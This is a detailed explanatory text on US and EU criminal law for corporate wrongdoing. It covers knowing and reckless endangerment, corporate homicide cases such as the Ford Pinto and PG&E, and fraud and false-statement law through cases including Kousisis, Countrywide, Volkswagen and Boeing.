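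The first company convicted of knowing endangerment was Protex Industries, which cleaned and repainted used 55-gallon drums in Colorado. Many of the drums had held toxic chemicals, and the employees who cleaned them had very little protection. According to the Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Protex Industries, Inc* (1989), government experts testified that two of the three workers named in the charges had a form of solvent poisoning that changes personality and weakens impulse control. This form usually goes away once exposure ends, but the two men might also have had a permanent form that damages memory and learning. All three workers had a higher risk of cancer. The jury convicted Protex on 16 of 19 counts, including all three of endangerment. The trial judge fined the company $7.6 million but suspended most of it.

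The trial judge told the Protex jury that an imminent danger is a condition that "could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious bodily injury" if nobody corrects it. Protex argued on appeal that the harm had to be substantially certain. The Tenth Circuit disagreed because the statute uses "substantially certain" to describe what the defendant must know about the danger, not how likely the injury must be. An employer who sends a worker up a rotten ladder can be certain that the worker is in danger without being certain that the ladder will break. On this reading, "imminent" danger can also include slow poisoning over months of work.

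Protex also pointed out that inspectors had taken soil samples in 1984 and 1985 but never sent it the results, even though the law required them to. The court accepted that the government had acted improperly, but held that this was no defence because Protex had its own duty to ensure it complied.

The Clean Water Act offers workers less protection. John Borowski's company in Burlington, Massachusetts, plated nickel onto mirrors for aerospace guidance systems, and its employees emptied spent nickel and nitric acid baths by hand into sinks that drained to the public sewer. They had daily nosebleeds, chest pains and blisters. A jury convicted Borowski and the company of knowing endangerment, but the First Circuit ordered acquittals in *United States v. Borowski* (1992). Borowski had broken the rules on what could enter the sewer, but the employees were in danger because they handled the chemicals,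 and the danger would have been the same if nothing had gone down the drain. The court called the conduct "utterly reprehensible" but noted that the Clean Water Act exists to protect water, while RCRA deals with how companies handle hazardous substances.

### Seventeen years for Allan Elias

Allan Elias owned a fertiliser company near Soda Springs, Idaho. In August 1996 he wanted to store sulphuric acid in a 25,000-gallon tank that his previous business had used for waste from a cyanide process. One to two tons of hardened sludge still lay on the bottom. Elias ordered four employees to wash it out, and two of them climbed in wearing ordinary work clothes. They came out after about 15 minutes with sore throats, an early symptom of exposure to cyanide gas.

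The next morning the employees asked again for safety equipment. Elias said he would get it but told them to keep working in the meantime. About 45 minutes later one of them, 20-year-old Scott Dominguez, collapsed inside the tank. The manhole was only 22 inches wide and Elias had provided no rescue equipment, so it took nearly an hour to get him out. Elias told the fire chief and the doctor treating Dominguez that there was no cyanide in the tank. The doctor sent for a cyanide antidote anyway, and Dominguez responded to it, but he suffered permanent brain damage. Elias then backdated a safety permit for the work. Weeks later he had another employee bury the same sludge without protection.

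A jury convicted Elias of knowing endangerment, two counts of illegal disposal and one of lying about the permit. The Department of Justice's *Idaho Man Given Longest-Ever Sentence for Environmental Crime* (2000) reported that he was sentenced to 17 years. The maximum for endangerment was 15 years, so the judge reached 17 by making Elias serve part of the sentence for another count on top of the 15. One of the prosecutors was David Uhlmann, who later wrote about prosecutors' discretion.

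Elias objected on appeal that the judge had told jurors the government did not need to show he "actually intended to harm or endanger any person". In *United States v. Elias* (2001), the Ninth Circuit found the instruction clumsy but upheld the conviction. The government had to show that Elias knew his conduct was substantially certain to cause danger, but not that he aimed to hurt his workers. The court struck out an order to pay Dominguez $6.3 million because Congress had not authorised restitution for this crime. Judges could order restitution for lying to investigators, but Elias's lie had not injured Dominguez. According to Wastewater Digest's *Supreme Court Rejects Appeal Over Cyanide Poisoning* (2002), the Supreme Court let the conviction and prison sentence stand.

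The injury was not an element of the endangerment charge, so Elias would have been just as guilty of it if Dominguez had climbed out unharmed. Elias would probably have served less time, though. Federal sentencing guidelines assign each crime a level, which judges convert into a range of months. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2010 Federal Sentencing Guidelines Manual* (2010) starts knowing endangerment at level 24, or about four to five years for a first offender, and lists death or serious injury only as a possible reason for a higher sentence. Elias's four counts together came to level 36, or about 16 to 20 years.

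### Reckless endangerment

Most states have a broader offence that is not specific to pollution. Many legislators based theirs on section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code, which makes it a misdemeanour to recklessly engage in conduct that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". Under the Code, disregarding a risk is reckless only if doing so is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation.

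New York divides reckless endangerment into two degrees. The second degree, a misdemeanour, covers recklessly creating a substantial risk of serious physical injury. The first degree, a felony, requires a grave risk of death and "circumstances evincing a depraved indifference to human life". In 2006 New York's highest court ruled on the case of Gabriel Feingold, who had tried to kill himself by filling his twelfth-floor Manhattan apartment with gas. A spark, apparently from the refrigerator, set off an explosion that wrecked neighbouring apartments but seriously injured no one else. The trial judge found that Feingold had been reckless but not depravedly indifferent to his neighbours. The highest court held that depraved indifference is a mental state that prosecutors must prove, and reduced the conviction to the second degree.

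| Offence | Required conduct | Required danger | Mental state towards the danger | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing endangerment, RCRA and Clean Water Act | A violation of the statute | Imminent danger of death or serious injury | Knowledge | 15 years |
| Knowing endangerment, Clean Air Act | Release of a listed toxic substance outdoors | The same | Knowledge | 15 years |
| Model Penal Code 211.2 | Any | Possible danger of death or serious injury | Recklessness | 1 year |
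| New York, second degree | Any | Substantial risk of serious injury | Recklessness | 364 days |
| New York, first degree | Any | Grave risk of death | Recklessness and depraved indifference | 7 years |

The state offence is easier to prove, but prosecutors still have to show that the defendant was aware of the risk. Suppose the plating factory keeps cyanide waste and acid waste in separate tanks because mixing them produces a lethal gas. An engineer tells the manager that a pipe between the tanks has cracked and there might be a one in five chance that acid is leaking through. The manager sends a cleaner in anyway. This is probably reckless endangerment, even if no acid has leaked and the cleaner comes out unharmed, because section 211.2 covers conduct that "may place" someone in danger. A manager who had never thought about the pipe would be negligent at most, however obvious the crack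 was.

Knowing endangerment would be harder to prove, because the manager thought gas might be present but did not believe it was. A prosecutor could reply that sending someone into a room with a one in five chance of lethal gas is itself dangerous, and that the manager knew about that chance. Courts have not settled which view is right.

### When people die

If someone dies, state prosecutors can charge homicide, but they must prove that the defendant's conduct caused the death. Under the Model Penal Code, killing someone recklessly is manslaughter, while killing through gross negligence is a lesser crime. A defendant who knew enough about the danger can face a murder charge. Just Security describes the case of Marjorie Knoller, whose two large dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of their San Francisco apartment building. Knoller had ignored repeated warnings and about 30 earlier incidents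 in which the dogs were out of control or threatened people or other dogs. The California Supreme Court held that second-degree murder could rest on her awareness that she was endangering someone's life, without proof that death was highly probable.

Companies used to be safe from these charges. In 1909 New York's highest court dismissed a manslaughter indictment against a gas company because the statute defined homicide as the killing of one human being by "another", which the judges took to mean another human being. Most states now define "person" to include corporations. The best-known test of this change is the 1980 trial of Ford over the Pinto fuel-tank fire.

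The victims, two sisters and their cousin, all teenagers, died near Goshen, Indiana, in August 1978 after a van hit their 1973 Pinto from behind. Prosecutors wanted to show that Ford's own crash tests had revealed the tank's weakness and that the company could have improved it for a few dollars a car. But the judge kept most of Ford's internal documents from the jury. Because the relevant law was so new, jurors also had to concentrate on whether Ford had recklessly failed to warn owners or repair the cars in the 41 days before the crash. Ford had announced a recall that June, but the family had not received a notice. The company argued that the car met every federal standard in force when it was built and that the van was travelling at about 50 miles an hour. The jury acquitted Ford after four days.

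The maximum fine in Indiana would have been $30,000. Two years earlier, a California jury had awarded $125 million in punitive damages to a boy burned in another Pinto. The judge cut that to $3.5 million, which was still more than a hundred times the fine Ford risked.

Thirty years after Ford's trial, a gas pipeline belonging to the Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E) exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. Federal prosecutors charged PG&E with knowingly and willfully breaking pipeline safety rules and with obstructing the accident investigation, but not with homicide. The evidence showed that PG&E knew its pipeline records were incomplete or wrong. They listed the section that exploded as seamless pipe, but it had a defective welded seam. After pressure in some older pipelines had gone above the permitted level, the rules required PG&E to treat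 them as high-risk and test them by a method that could find bad welds, but PG&E used a cheaper method that could not.

In August 2016 a jury convicted the company on six of twelve counts, five under the safety rules and one for obstruction. None of the six convictions required proof that the breaches had caused the explosion. The judge imposed the maximum fine of $3 million, five years of probation and an outside monitor. Prosecutors had sought up to $562 million under the statute that allows fines of twice the offender's gain, but dropped the request while the jury was deliberating. California's utility regulator had already imposed a civil penalty of $1.6 billion.

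PG&E was still on probation in November 2018 when a worn hook broke on one of its transmission towers, which was nearly a century old. A live wire came loose and threw sparks into dry vegetation, starting a fire that destroyed most of the town of Paradise and killed 85 people. Five towers on the same line had collapsed in a storm in 2012, and local prosecutors found that the company had nevertheless cut back its inspections. In June 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter, for which California requires criminal negligence, and to one count of unlawfully causing a fire, which requires recklessness. The company was fined about $3.5 million, the most the law allowed, or roughly $41,000 for each manslaughter count, and prosecutors charged no executives.

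### Safety rules as evidence

The San Bruno prosecution was simpler than Ford's in one respect. Prosecutors did not have to prove how dangerous the pipeline was, because Congress had made it a crime to willfully break the pipeline rules. Breaking a safety rule that carries no criminal penalty of its own can still be evidence in an endangerment or manslaughter case.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces federal workplace safety rules, had already cited Elias for having no cyanide antidote kit, for not monitoring the air properly and for failing to train and equip his workers. It had told him that these failures created a "substantial probability of death or serious physical harm". In an unpublished memorandum issued alongside its main opinion, the Ninth Circuit held that jurors could hear about those warnings because they suggested that Elias knew the tank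 was dangerous. Prosecutors had similar evidence against Borowski from warning labels and suppliers' safety sheets.

A rule can also help jurors decide what a careful person would have done, since it usually reflects what regulators and industry think is necessary. But a breach alone does not prove recklessness. Suppose a regulation requires the plating factory to store drums of acid and cyanide at least 20 feet apart, and a new warehouse worker leaves them 18 feet apart. The worker may have no idea why the rule exists, and regulators usually build in a margin that makes a small breach harmless. If an inspector has explained the danger to the manager, who then stacks the drums side by side to save space, breaking the same rule is strong evidence of recklessness.

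Compliance similarly helps the defence but does not guarantee an acquittal, because a company may know about a danger that the regulator has missed. Ford's argument that the Pinto met federal standards made it harder to say that the company had departed grossly from what a law-abiding manufacturer would do. The federal standard for fuel tanks did not cover rear-end collisions when Ford built the car.

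### How likely must the danger be?

In May 1988, an eighth-grade class on a field trip found glass vials of human blood on a Staten Island beach. Investigators traced the vials to a Brooklyn laboratory whose co-owner, Geronimo Villegas, had been hiding them among rocks on the New Jersey bank of the Hudson River. Five of the roughly seventy vials from the beach contained hepatitis B, which can be fatal. A jury convicted Villegas of two counts of knowing endangerment under the Clean Water Act and two ordinary pollution counts.

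Judge Edward Korman of the federal trial court in Brooklyn overturned the endangerment verdicts in E.D.N.Y.'s *United States v. Villegas* (1991). He held that an imminent danger must be at least a "highly probable" consequence of the discharge, and that Villegas must have known this. The government's own virologist had said that infection was very likely if a broken, contaminated vial cut someone's skin, but that the risk of this happening was low. Korman reasoned that if an expert thought the danger was remote, the evidence could not show that Villegas knew it was highly probable. According to ELR's case summary, *United States v. Plaza Health Lab., Inc* (1993), an appeals court threw out the other two convictions in 1993 because a human being is not a "point source", the kind of outlet the Clean Water Act regulates.

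Korman's test is hard to reconcile with the Tenth Circuit's decision in Protex. In a footnote, he described the required knowledge as awareness that death or serious injury was highly probable, which removes most of the difference between danger and harm. Under his test, an employer who gave a worker a one in three chance of fatal poisoning might not be guilty. The Tenth Circuit's reading, which requires certainty only about the danger, fits the statute better. Korman did have reason for caution, because the offence can bring 15 years in prison and the word "imminent" must exclude some risks. A jury also had difficulty with the charge against Attique Ahmad, the Texas store owner whose gasoline ran into the sewers. It convicted him of two pollution counts but could not agree on knowing endangerment, despite the risk of an explosion.

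State courts have been more willing to find recklessness when the chance of harm is small. In 1997 Nathan Hall, a ski-lift operator, was skiing down a slope in Vail, Colorado, too fast to control his direction, and hit and killed another skier. Two lower courts rejected a manslaughter charge because they thought such a collision was unlikely to be fatal. The Colorado Supreme Court reinstated it in 2000. It held that a risk can be substantial even if the chance of harm is well below 50%, and that a low chance can be enough if the possible harm is great. Its example was someone who points a revolver loaded with one bullet at another person's head and pulls the trigger. A jury later convicted Hall of the lesser crime of criminally negligent homicide.

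Courts have also disagreed about how specifically a defendant must foresee the danger. In 1976 an explosion at a chewing-gum factory in Queens, New York, killed six workers. An insurer had warned the owner, Warner-Lambert, that dust from a powdered lubricant could explode, and the company had not finished making the recommended changes. A grand jury indicted the company and several managers for manslaughter and criminally negligent homicide. New York's highest court dismissed the charges in 1980 because nobody could show what had set off the dust, which meant prosecutors could not prove that the defendants should have foreseen that trigger.

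The highest court in Massachusetts took a broader view after the Cocoanut Grove nightclub fire, which killed nearly 500 people in Boston in 1942. The owner, Barnett Welansky, was in hospital that night and had no part in starting the fire, but he was responsible for a crowded club with locked or hidden exits. The court upheld his manslaughter convictions, although nobody could have predicted exactly how a fire would start. The Massachusetts view makes more sense for disasters with many possible triggers, such as a blast in a factory full of explosive dust, where it hardly matters morally which spark set it off.

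These cases don't settle whether it is a crime to create a very small chance of enormous harm. Suppose a chemical plant stands above a town of 20,000 people, and poor maintenance creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a leak that would kill everyone in the town. That is an average of two deaths a year, six times the expected deaths from sending one worker into a tank with a one in three chance of dying. Yet a prosecutor would find the tank case much easier. Under Korman's test, the plant's managers could never be guilty of knowing endangerment. The Colorado court's reasoning might support a charge of reckless endangerment, but the revolver in its example had a one in six chance of killing, and no court has said how far below that a risk can go and still support the charge.

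Courts have reasons to hesitate before treating a small chance of mass death as reckless endangerment. A jury can see that a tank contains cyanide, but a 1 in 10,000 estimate depends on models, and another qualified expert may estimate one in a million. The prosecutor would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the risk was substantial and that the managers understood how large it was. The risk must also be unjustifiable. Dams, refineries and airliners all carry a small chance of mass death, and governments license them because the public benefits. Judges may reasonably think that legislators should decide which of these risks are acceptable, and that companies need to know the answer in advance. Some critics of AI companies nevertheless argue that developing the most advanced systems is already reckless endangerment.

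Knowing that a disaster happened can also bias judgments about whether a precaution was warranted. In an experiment published in 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked participants about a city that could pay to guard against a flood. About a quarter of those deciding beforehand thought the precaution was worthwhile. Of those who learned that a flood had happened, more than half found the city negligent for not taking it. A prosecution brought before anything goes wrong avoids this bias, but then the jury has no accident to show that the danger was real.

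The strongest argument for prosecuting a company for creating a risk, before any accident happens, is that some accidents could kill thousands of people. No fine or prison term would match that harm, and the company might not survive to pay. But this argument works better for specific rules than for a general offence of endangerment. If Congress makes it a crime to skip a particular pipeline test, a prosecutor can prove that the company knowingly skipped it without having to show how likely the pipeline was to explode.

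### Europe's mixture of rule and danger

The European Union combines the two approaches in its Environmental Crime Directive (2024/1203), which sets minimum standards for national criminal law. For many of the offences, including illegal discharges and waste handling, prosecutors must show that the conduct was unlawful and caused, or was likely to cause, death, serious injury or substantial environmental damage. They must also prove intent or, for most of these offences, at least serious negligence. Unlike knowing endangerment in the United States, these offences do not require the danger to be imminent, and a manager who should have noticed the danger can be guilty without knowing about it.

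When courts assess whether conduct was likely to cause environmental damage, the directive also requires them to consider factors such as how far a discharge exceeded the legal limit, whether the substance is classified as hazardous and whether the company lacked a permit for a dangerous activity. Breaking a rule therefore counts as evidence of danger, much as OSHA's warnings did against Elias, but prosecutors do not have to calculate a probability. For the gravest intentional offences that cause death, the maximum sentence must be at least ten years. For companies, the maximum fine for most of the offences must be at least 5% of worldwide turnover or €40 million, whereas PG&E was fined about $3.5 million for 84 deaths.

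A directive cannot make anyone a criminal until national legislators put it into their own law. The deadline for doing so was 21 May 2026, according to UCLA Law's *EU Environmental Crime Directive Deadline* (2026), and most countries missed it. The European Commission's *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives* records that the Commission began infringement proceedings against 23 member states, including Germany, France, Spain and Poland, and gave them two months to respond. Green Savers' *Bruxelas processa Lisboa e outras 22 capitais* (2026), a Portuguese news report, dates the start of the proceedings to 15 July. Denmark and Ireland are not bound by the directive, so only Bulgaria and Italy had met the Commission's requirements. In late November, Observador's *Diretiva sobre criminalidade ambiental por transferir há seis meses* (2026) reported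 that Portugal was still applying the previous directive, from 2008.

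## When does a broken promise or a false report become fraud?

A company that endangers nobody can still commit a serious crime if it lies to get money. The main federal offence is wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison, five years more than knowing endangerment. It applies to every kind of business, so prosecutors can use it even if the company broke no regulation.

The Supreme Court went through the statute, 18 U.S.C. 1343, in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a case about painting contracts. Under its text and the Court's earlier decisions, prosecutors must prove that:

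1. The defendant devised a scheme to obtain money or property.
2. The scheme relied on false statements or promises.
3. The falsehood was material, meaning that it could influence the victim's decision.
4. The defendant intended to defraud the victim.
5. The defendant used an interstate wire, such as a phone line or the internet, to carry out the scheme.

The crime is the scheme itself, so a defendant can be guilty even if the victim sees through the lie and pays nothing. A single email across a state line meets the wire requirement, so that requirement rarely protects defendants. The mail fraud law has almost the same wording for schemes that use the mail.

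### Was the promise false when made?

Breaking a contract is usually not fraud, because most people who break a promise meant to keep it when they made it. In the plating factory's deal with the carmaker, the question is whether, when the manager took the deposit, he or she meant to make the parts. Suppose the carmaker paid $200,000 in January and no parts ever arrived. The carmaker can't tell from that alone whether the manager dropped the order in May for a better-paying customer or never meant to fill it.

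Older criminal law did not cover even a manager who never intended to keep a promise, because courts held that a false pretence had to concern an existing fact and a promise concerns the future. A separate opinion in the Pennsylvania case *Commonwealth v. Gallo* describes how the state's modern theft statute dropped that limit and links the change to the Model Penal Code. The newer approach treats a promise as a statement of what the speaker intends now, so a promise is false when made if the speaker does not intend to keep it.

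*Theft by Fraud*, McKee's criminal law text, names section 223.3 of the Model Penal Code as the main authority on theft by deception. Under that section, a jury may convict someone for a promise they never meant to keep, but it may not infer that intent merely because they broke the promise. Pennsylvania adopted the same safeguard in its *Theft by deception* statute, under which an intention not to perform "shall not be inferred from the fact alone" that the person did not perform.

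New York also follows this rule. A jury there convicted a seller of larceny who took $20,300 for a log-home kit and never delivered it. The appeals court, in an opinion that Law.co reproduces, reversed the conviction and dismissed the indictment because a broken promise by itself did not prove that the seller had lied.

Prosecutors therefore look for evidence from the time of the promise. At the factory, this might be a January email saying that the owners were about to sell the plating line, or bank records showing that the manager spent the deposit on old debts the day it arrived. Evidence that three other customers paid deposits and received nothing would also help, because repeated failures are harder to explain as bad luck.

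A manager can also start lying after the contract begins. Suppose the manager took the deposit honestly and gave up on the order in May, then told the carmaker that the parts were half finished and got another $200,000. The manager obtained only the second payment by fraud.

### Bad loans and good painting

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, applied the timing rule in *United States ex rel. O'Donnell v. Countrywide Home Loans, Inc.* (2016), a case involving a very large sum. In 2007, as the market for risky mortgages collapsed, the lender Countrywide moved its subprime division into ordinary lending and introduced a loan process called the High Speed Swim Lane. It sold the loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. Countrywide promised in its contracts that the loans would be of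 investment quality on the day it transferred them. Three senior managers received warnings from employees and in internal quality reports that many were not, and the company sold them anyway.

The government sued under a law that imposes civil penalties for mail or wire fraud affecting a federally insured bank. The jury sided with the government, and the trial court ordered the bank to pay $1.27 billion and Rebecca Mairone, the division's chief operating officer, to pay $1 million, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2016). The Second Circuit reversed both judgments. Although the case was civil, the ruling matters to prosecutors because the penalty law uses the criminal definition of fraud.

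The court held that a promise in a contract is fraudulent only if the person making it intends, when signing, to break it. Simpson Thacher's memo *Second Circuit* (2016) explains that proof of a later breach is not enough, even if the breach was willful. The government had offered no evidence of dishonest intentions when Countrywide signed, and it had not shown that any of the three managers negotiated the contracts or discussed the loans with Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac.

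The decision is open to criticism, because Countrywide had promised that the loans would be good on the day of each transfer. A buyer could reasonably take each sale as a fresh assurance, and the managers knew that the assurance was wrong. The court had a reason to leave the dispute to contract law. According to Potter's *I Meant it at the Time*, it gave weight to the remedy the parties had already agreed on, under which Countrywide would buy back defective loans. But that remedy does little for a buyer who does not know which loans are defective.

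The result might have been different if a manager had signed a certificate of quality for each batch. Potter notes that the court distinguished earlier cases such as *United States v. Naiman* (2000), in which the defendant submitted false certificates of compliance under government contracts. A new lie told to get paid can be fraud even if the original promise was honest. Companies that must certify compliance every month therefore run a greater criminal risk than those that promise it once.

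In the *Kousisis* case, the customer had no complaint about the work. Stamatios Kousisis managed projects for Alpha Painting and Construction, which bid to help restore a bridge and a railway station in Philadelphia. Federal grants covered much of the cost, so Pennsylvania's transport department required bidders to give a share of the work to small businesses with owners classed as disadvantaged. Kousisis said Alpha would buy about $6.4 million of painting supplies from one such business, Markias. But Alpha dealt directly with its real suppliers and had them send their invoices through Markias, which added a few percent and passed them on. Alpha made a gross profit of more than $20 million, and Markias earned about $170,000 for handling the paperwork.

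A jury convicted Kousisis and Alpha of wire fraud and conspiracy, and the judge sentenced Kousisis to nearly six years in prison. They argued that nobody can defraud a customer who gets its money's worth. All nine Supreme Court justices voted to uphold the convictions, seven of them in an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett. She reasoned that the statute never mentions loss, and that someone who lies to win a contract obtains the customer's money even if the customer gets something equally valuable. She cited an 1840 Maine case in which a man traded away a horse that he falsely said was a particular horse called "the Charley". He was guilty even though he insisted that his horse was just as good.

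Kousisis went to prison even though Pennsylvania received good painting, because he was already lying when he bid. The government never proved that Countrywide was lying when it made its contracts with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, so selling them bad loans was not fraud. Kousisis also sent the state false reports of payments to Markias during the work, so he would have had difficulty defending himself even under the Second Circuit's rule.

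### How much must the lie matter?

Justice Neil Gorsuch voted to uphold the convictions but worried that the majority's reasoning would turn small lies into federal felonies. His example was a babysitter who lies about a criminal record to get hired and then takes excellent care of the children. He would have required proof that the victim did not get what it had bargained for.

The majority relied instead on materiality to exclude trivial lies, but it did not decide how important a lie must be. Under one possible test, a lie is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to the statement in deciding what to do. Under a stricter test, the lie must go to the essence of the bargain. Oddly, the government argued for the stricter test and the defendants for the looser one. Most parents would attach importance to a babysitter's criminal record, so the looser test would not help Gorsuch's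 babysitter. The stricter test might help if a jury decided that the essence of the bargain was good childcare.

The choice could have mattered to Kousisis. Justice Clarence Thomas doubted that Kousisis's lies were material, since the contracts were for bridge repairs and the rules about disadvantaged businesses had no effect on the quality of the work. Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought the rules were material. The Court did not have to decide because Kousisis had not contested materiality.

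Until the Court chooses a test, companies cannot be sure which false assurances about ethics, sourcing or safety could lead to a fraud charge. If a customer wrote such a requirement into the contract and made payment depend on it, prosecutors have a strong case under either test. Their case is much weaker if the assurance was a line in a brochure that the customer never mentioned.

### Lies that wire fraud does not cover

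The wire fraud statute protects only money and property, and the Supreme Court has read "property" narrowly. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), a developer conspired with a board member of a nonprofit that was awarding construction work to write the bidding requirements so that the developer's company would win. Prosecutors argued that the scheme deprived the nonprofit of information it needed to control its own assets. The Court rejected this theory because such information is not a traditional form of property.

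The line between this case and *Kousisis* is thin, since both contractors used deception to win work. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) suggests that the convictions in *Ciminelli* might have survived if prosecutors had accused the developer of lying to get the nonprofit's money. It applies the same reasoning to an executive at a sporting goods chain who secretly took a cut of the fees the chain paid a property broker. After *Ciminelli*, prosecutors cannot base a fraud case on the chain's lost right to know. They might still argue that the executive's concealment induced the chain to pay the broker, but courts have not yet tested that approach.

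A government licence is not property either, at least while the government still holds it. The Court decided in 2000 that deceiving a state into issuing a gaming licence interferes with the state's power to regulate but does not take its property. When the factory manager puts a false zinc figure in the April report to protect the permit, the EPA likewise loses no money or property, so the lie to the agency is not wire fraud. But prosecutors could charge wire fraud if the manager sends the same false figure to the carmaker to keep its orders, and the carmaker buys only from suppliers that comply with their permits.

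A second gap concerns statements that are true but misleading. Patrick Thompson borrowed $110,000 from a bank, and later another $109,000. After the bank failed, an agent for the federal deposit insurer billed him for about $269,000, including interest. Thompson disputed the bill, saying he had borrowed $110,000. A jury convicted him under 18 U.S.C. 1014, which punishes false statements meant to influence the insurer's handling of a loan. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the law does not cover statements that are misleading but true.

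The Court left open whether Thompson was guilty and told the appeals court to decide whether a reasonable jury could have found his words false in context. He had conceded that "$110,000" would be a false answer to the question "did you borrow $269,000?"

*Thompson* will not protect most people who deceive with half-truths. Roberts pointed out that many other statutes punish "false or misleading" statements, and that securities law covers omissions that make a statement misleading. Courts have also allowed wire fraud cases based on half-truths. The judge in the *Countrywide* trial told jurors that a true statement could be misleading if it left out facts needed to correct a false impression. The doctor in Roberts's example might escape a law that covers only false statements, but not a fraud charge over the fee.

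### When the government is the customer

A company that sells to the government or accepts its grants can turn an ordinary violation into a fraud case each time it asks for payment. The main civil law is the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its loss plus a penalty for each false claim. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. The *Countrywide* case began this way in 2012, when former employee Edward O'Donnell sued.

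Suppose the factory plates parts for the Army under a contract that requires it to comply with its discharge permit. In April it discharges too much zinc, and in May it sends the Army an invoice stating that it has met all the terms of the contract. The discharge is still a matter for the EPA, but the invoice may be a false claim, even if the parts are perfect. Likewise, if a research grant requires the recipient to confirm with each request for funds that it is following the grant's safety rules, a request made while breaking those rules may be a false claim.

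The violation also has to be material, meaning that it matters to the government's decision to pay. The Supreme Court required this in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), which Thomas summarised in his *Kousisis* opinion. Labelling a requirement a condition of payment does not by itself make it material. If officials regularly pay in full when they know that contractors have broken the requirement, that is strong evidence that it is not material. The Court gave the example of a health contractor that is required to buy American-made staplers. The contractor does not defraud the government every time it submits a bill without mentioning that it uses foreign ones. If the Army has kept paying suppliers that it knew were breaking their discharge permits, the factory has a good defence.

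A criminal case over the same invoice requires stronger evidence of a person's state of mind. Under the False Claims Act, a company acts "knowingly" if it recklessly disregards whether its claim is true, and the government need not prove intent to defraud. If the factory's billing clerk certified compliance every month without anyone looking at the laboratory's results, the factory could owe triple damages. To convict the clerk of making a false claim, a felony under 18 U.S.C. 287, prosecutors would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the clerk knew it was false. For wire fraud, they would have to prove intent to deceive the Army.

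### Lying to a regulator

A regulator that receives a false report has usually lost no money, so prosecutors turn to other laws.

| Law | What the lie or act must affect | State of mind | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act (civil) | A payment from the government | Knowledge or reckless disregard | None |
| Wire fraud, 18 U.S.C. 1343 | Anyone's money or property | Intent to defraud | 20 years |
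| False statements, 18 U.S.C. 1001 | Any federal matter | Knowledge and willfulness | 5 years |
| Conspiracy to defraud the United States, 18 U.S.C. 371 | Any lawful function of the federal government | Agreement to obstruct it by deceit | 5 years |
| Obstruction, 18 U.S.C. 1512(c) | An official proceeding | Corrupt intent | 20 years |

The false-statements law covers unsworn statements, including answers to an inspector's questions, if they are material. It also covers hiding a material fact by a trick or scheme, which makes a defence based on *Thompson* harder. In *Kousisis*, Barrett explained that the laws on false statements and on conspiracy to defraud the United States cover lies that the wire fraud law does not, because neither requires a scheme to obtain money or property.

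If the factory's manager and technician falsified the April figure together, then deleted the laboratory's emails after learning of a grand jury investigation, they would commit obstruction of justice in addition to the false statement and the conspiracy.

Volkswagen did nearly all of this on a much larger scale. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company's engineers began designing a new diesel engine for the American market in 2006. They realised that they could not meet stricter nitrogen oxide limits with a car that enough people would want, so they wrote software that detected the standard emissions test from its published driving pattern. The cars met the limit during tests but produced up to 40 times the legal amount of pollution on the road. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of them in the United States as "clean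 diesel".

In March 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published measurements showing that some Volkswagen cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. When regulators in California and at the EPA asked why, Volkswagen employees spent more than 18 months giving them test results and presentations that blamed innocent technical faults. In 2014 the engineers also improved the software's ability to detect a test, and the company described the update as a fix for durability and emissions problems.

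Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in 2017, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty*: conspiracy to defraud the United States, commit wire fraud and violate the Clean Air Act; obstruction of justice, over documents that employees had destroyed; and importing goods by means of false statements. The company paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and another $1.5 billion to settle civil claims over pollution, customs and finance. Earlier civil settlements over the same cars came to $15.7 billion. A grand jury also indicted six executives and employees.

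If the engineers had misjudged the engine, the excess pollution would probably have led to a recall and civil penalties. Deliberate cheating made it a criminal case. Deceiving car buyers into paying for something they did not get was wire fraud. The deception also kept regulators from doing their job, which the law against conspiracy to defraud the United States prohibits. In 2026 the Justice Department stopped bringing criminal cases over tampering with emissions controls, but lying to a regulator about emissions is still a crime.

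### The Boeing case

Boeing faced the same kind of conspiracy charge after two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The company had changed a flight-control system that could push the plane's nose down, and the pilots were unfamiliar with the changes. In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the Federal Aviation Administration, the aviation safety regulator, about the system. They did not charge Boeing with homicide, and to prove the conspiracy they needed evidence that employees had deceived the regulator, but not that the deception had caused the crashes. In 2022 a jury acquitted one of the two employees, Mark Forkner, of wire fraud.

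Boeing admitted responsibility and signed a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors promise to drop a charge later if the company keeps to agreed terms. The victims' families objected that nobody had consulted them. The Justice Department believed it did not have to, because the people who died were not victims of the crime charged. Judge Reed O'Connor, who was hearing the case in Texas, disagreed. Under his ruling, people can be legal victims of a lie told to a regulator even if they never heard it.

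In May 2024 the department told O'Connor that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an effective programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty that July, but O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December as contrary to the public interest. In May 2025 the department gave up on a conviction and signed a non-prosecution agreement. Boeing agreed to put $1.1 billion towards fines, compensation for the families, and safety and quality improvements. The deal also let Boeing choose its compliance consultant, according to Fortune (2025).

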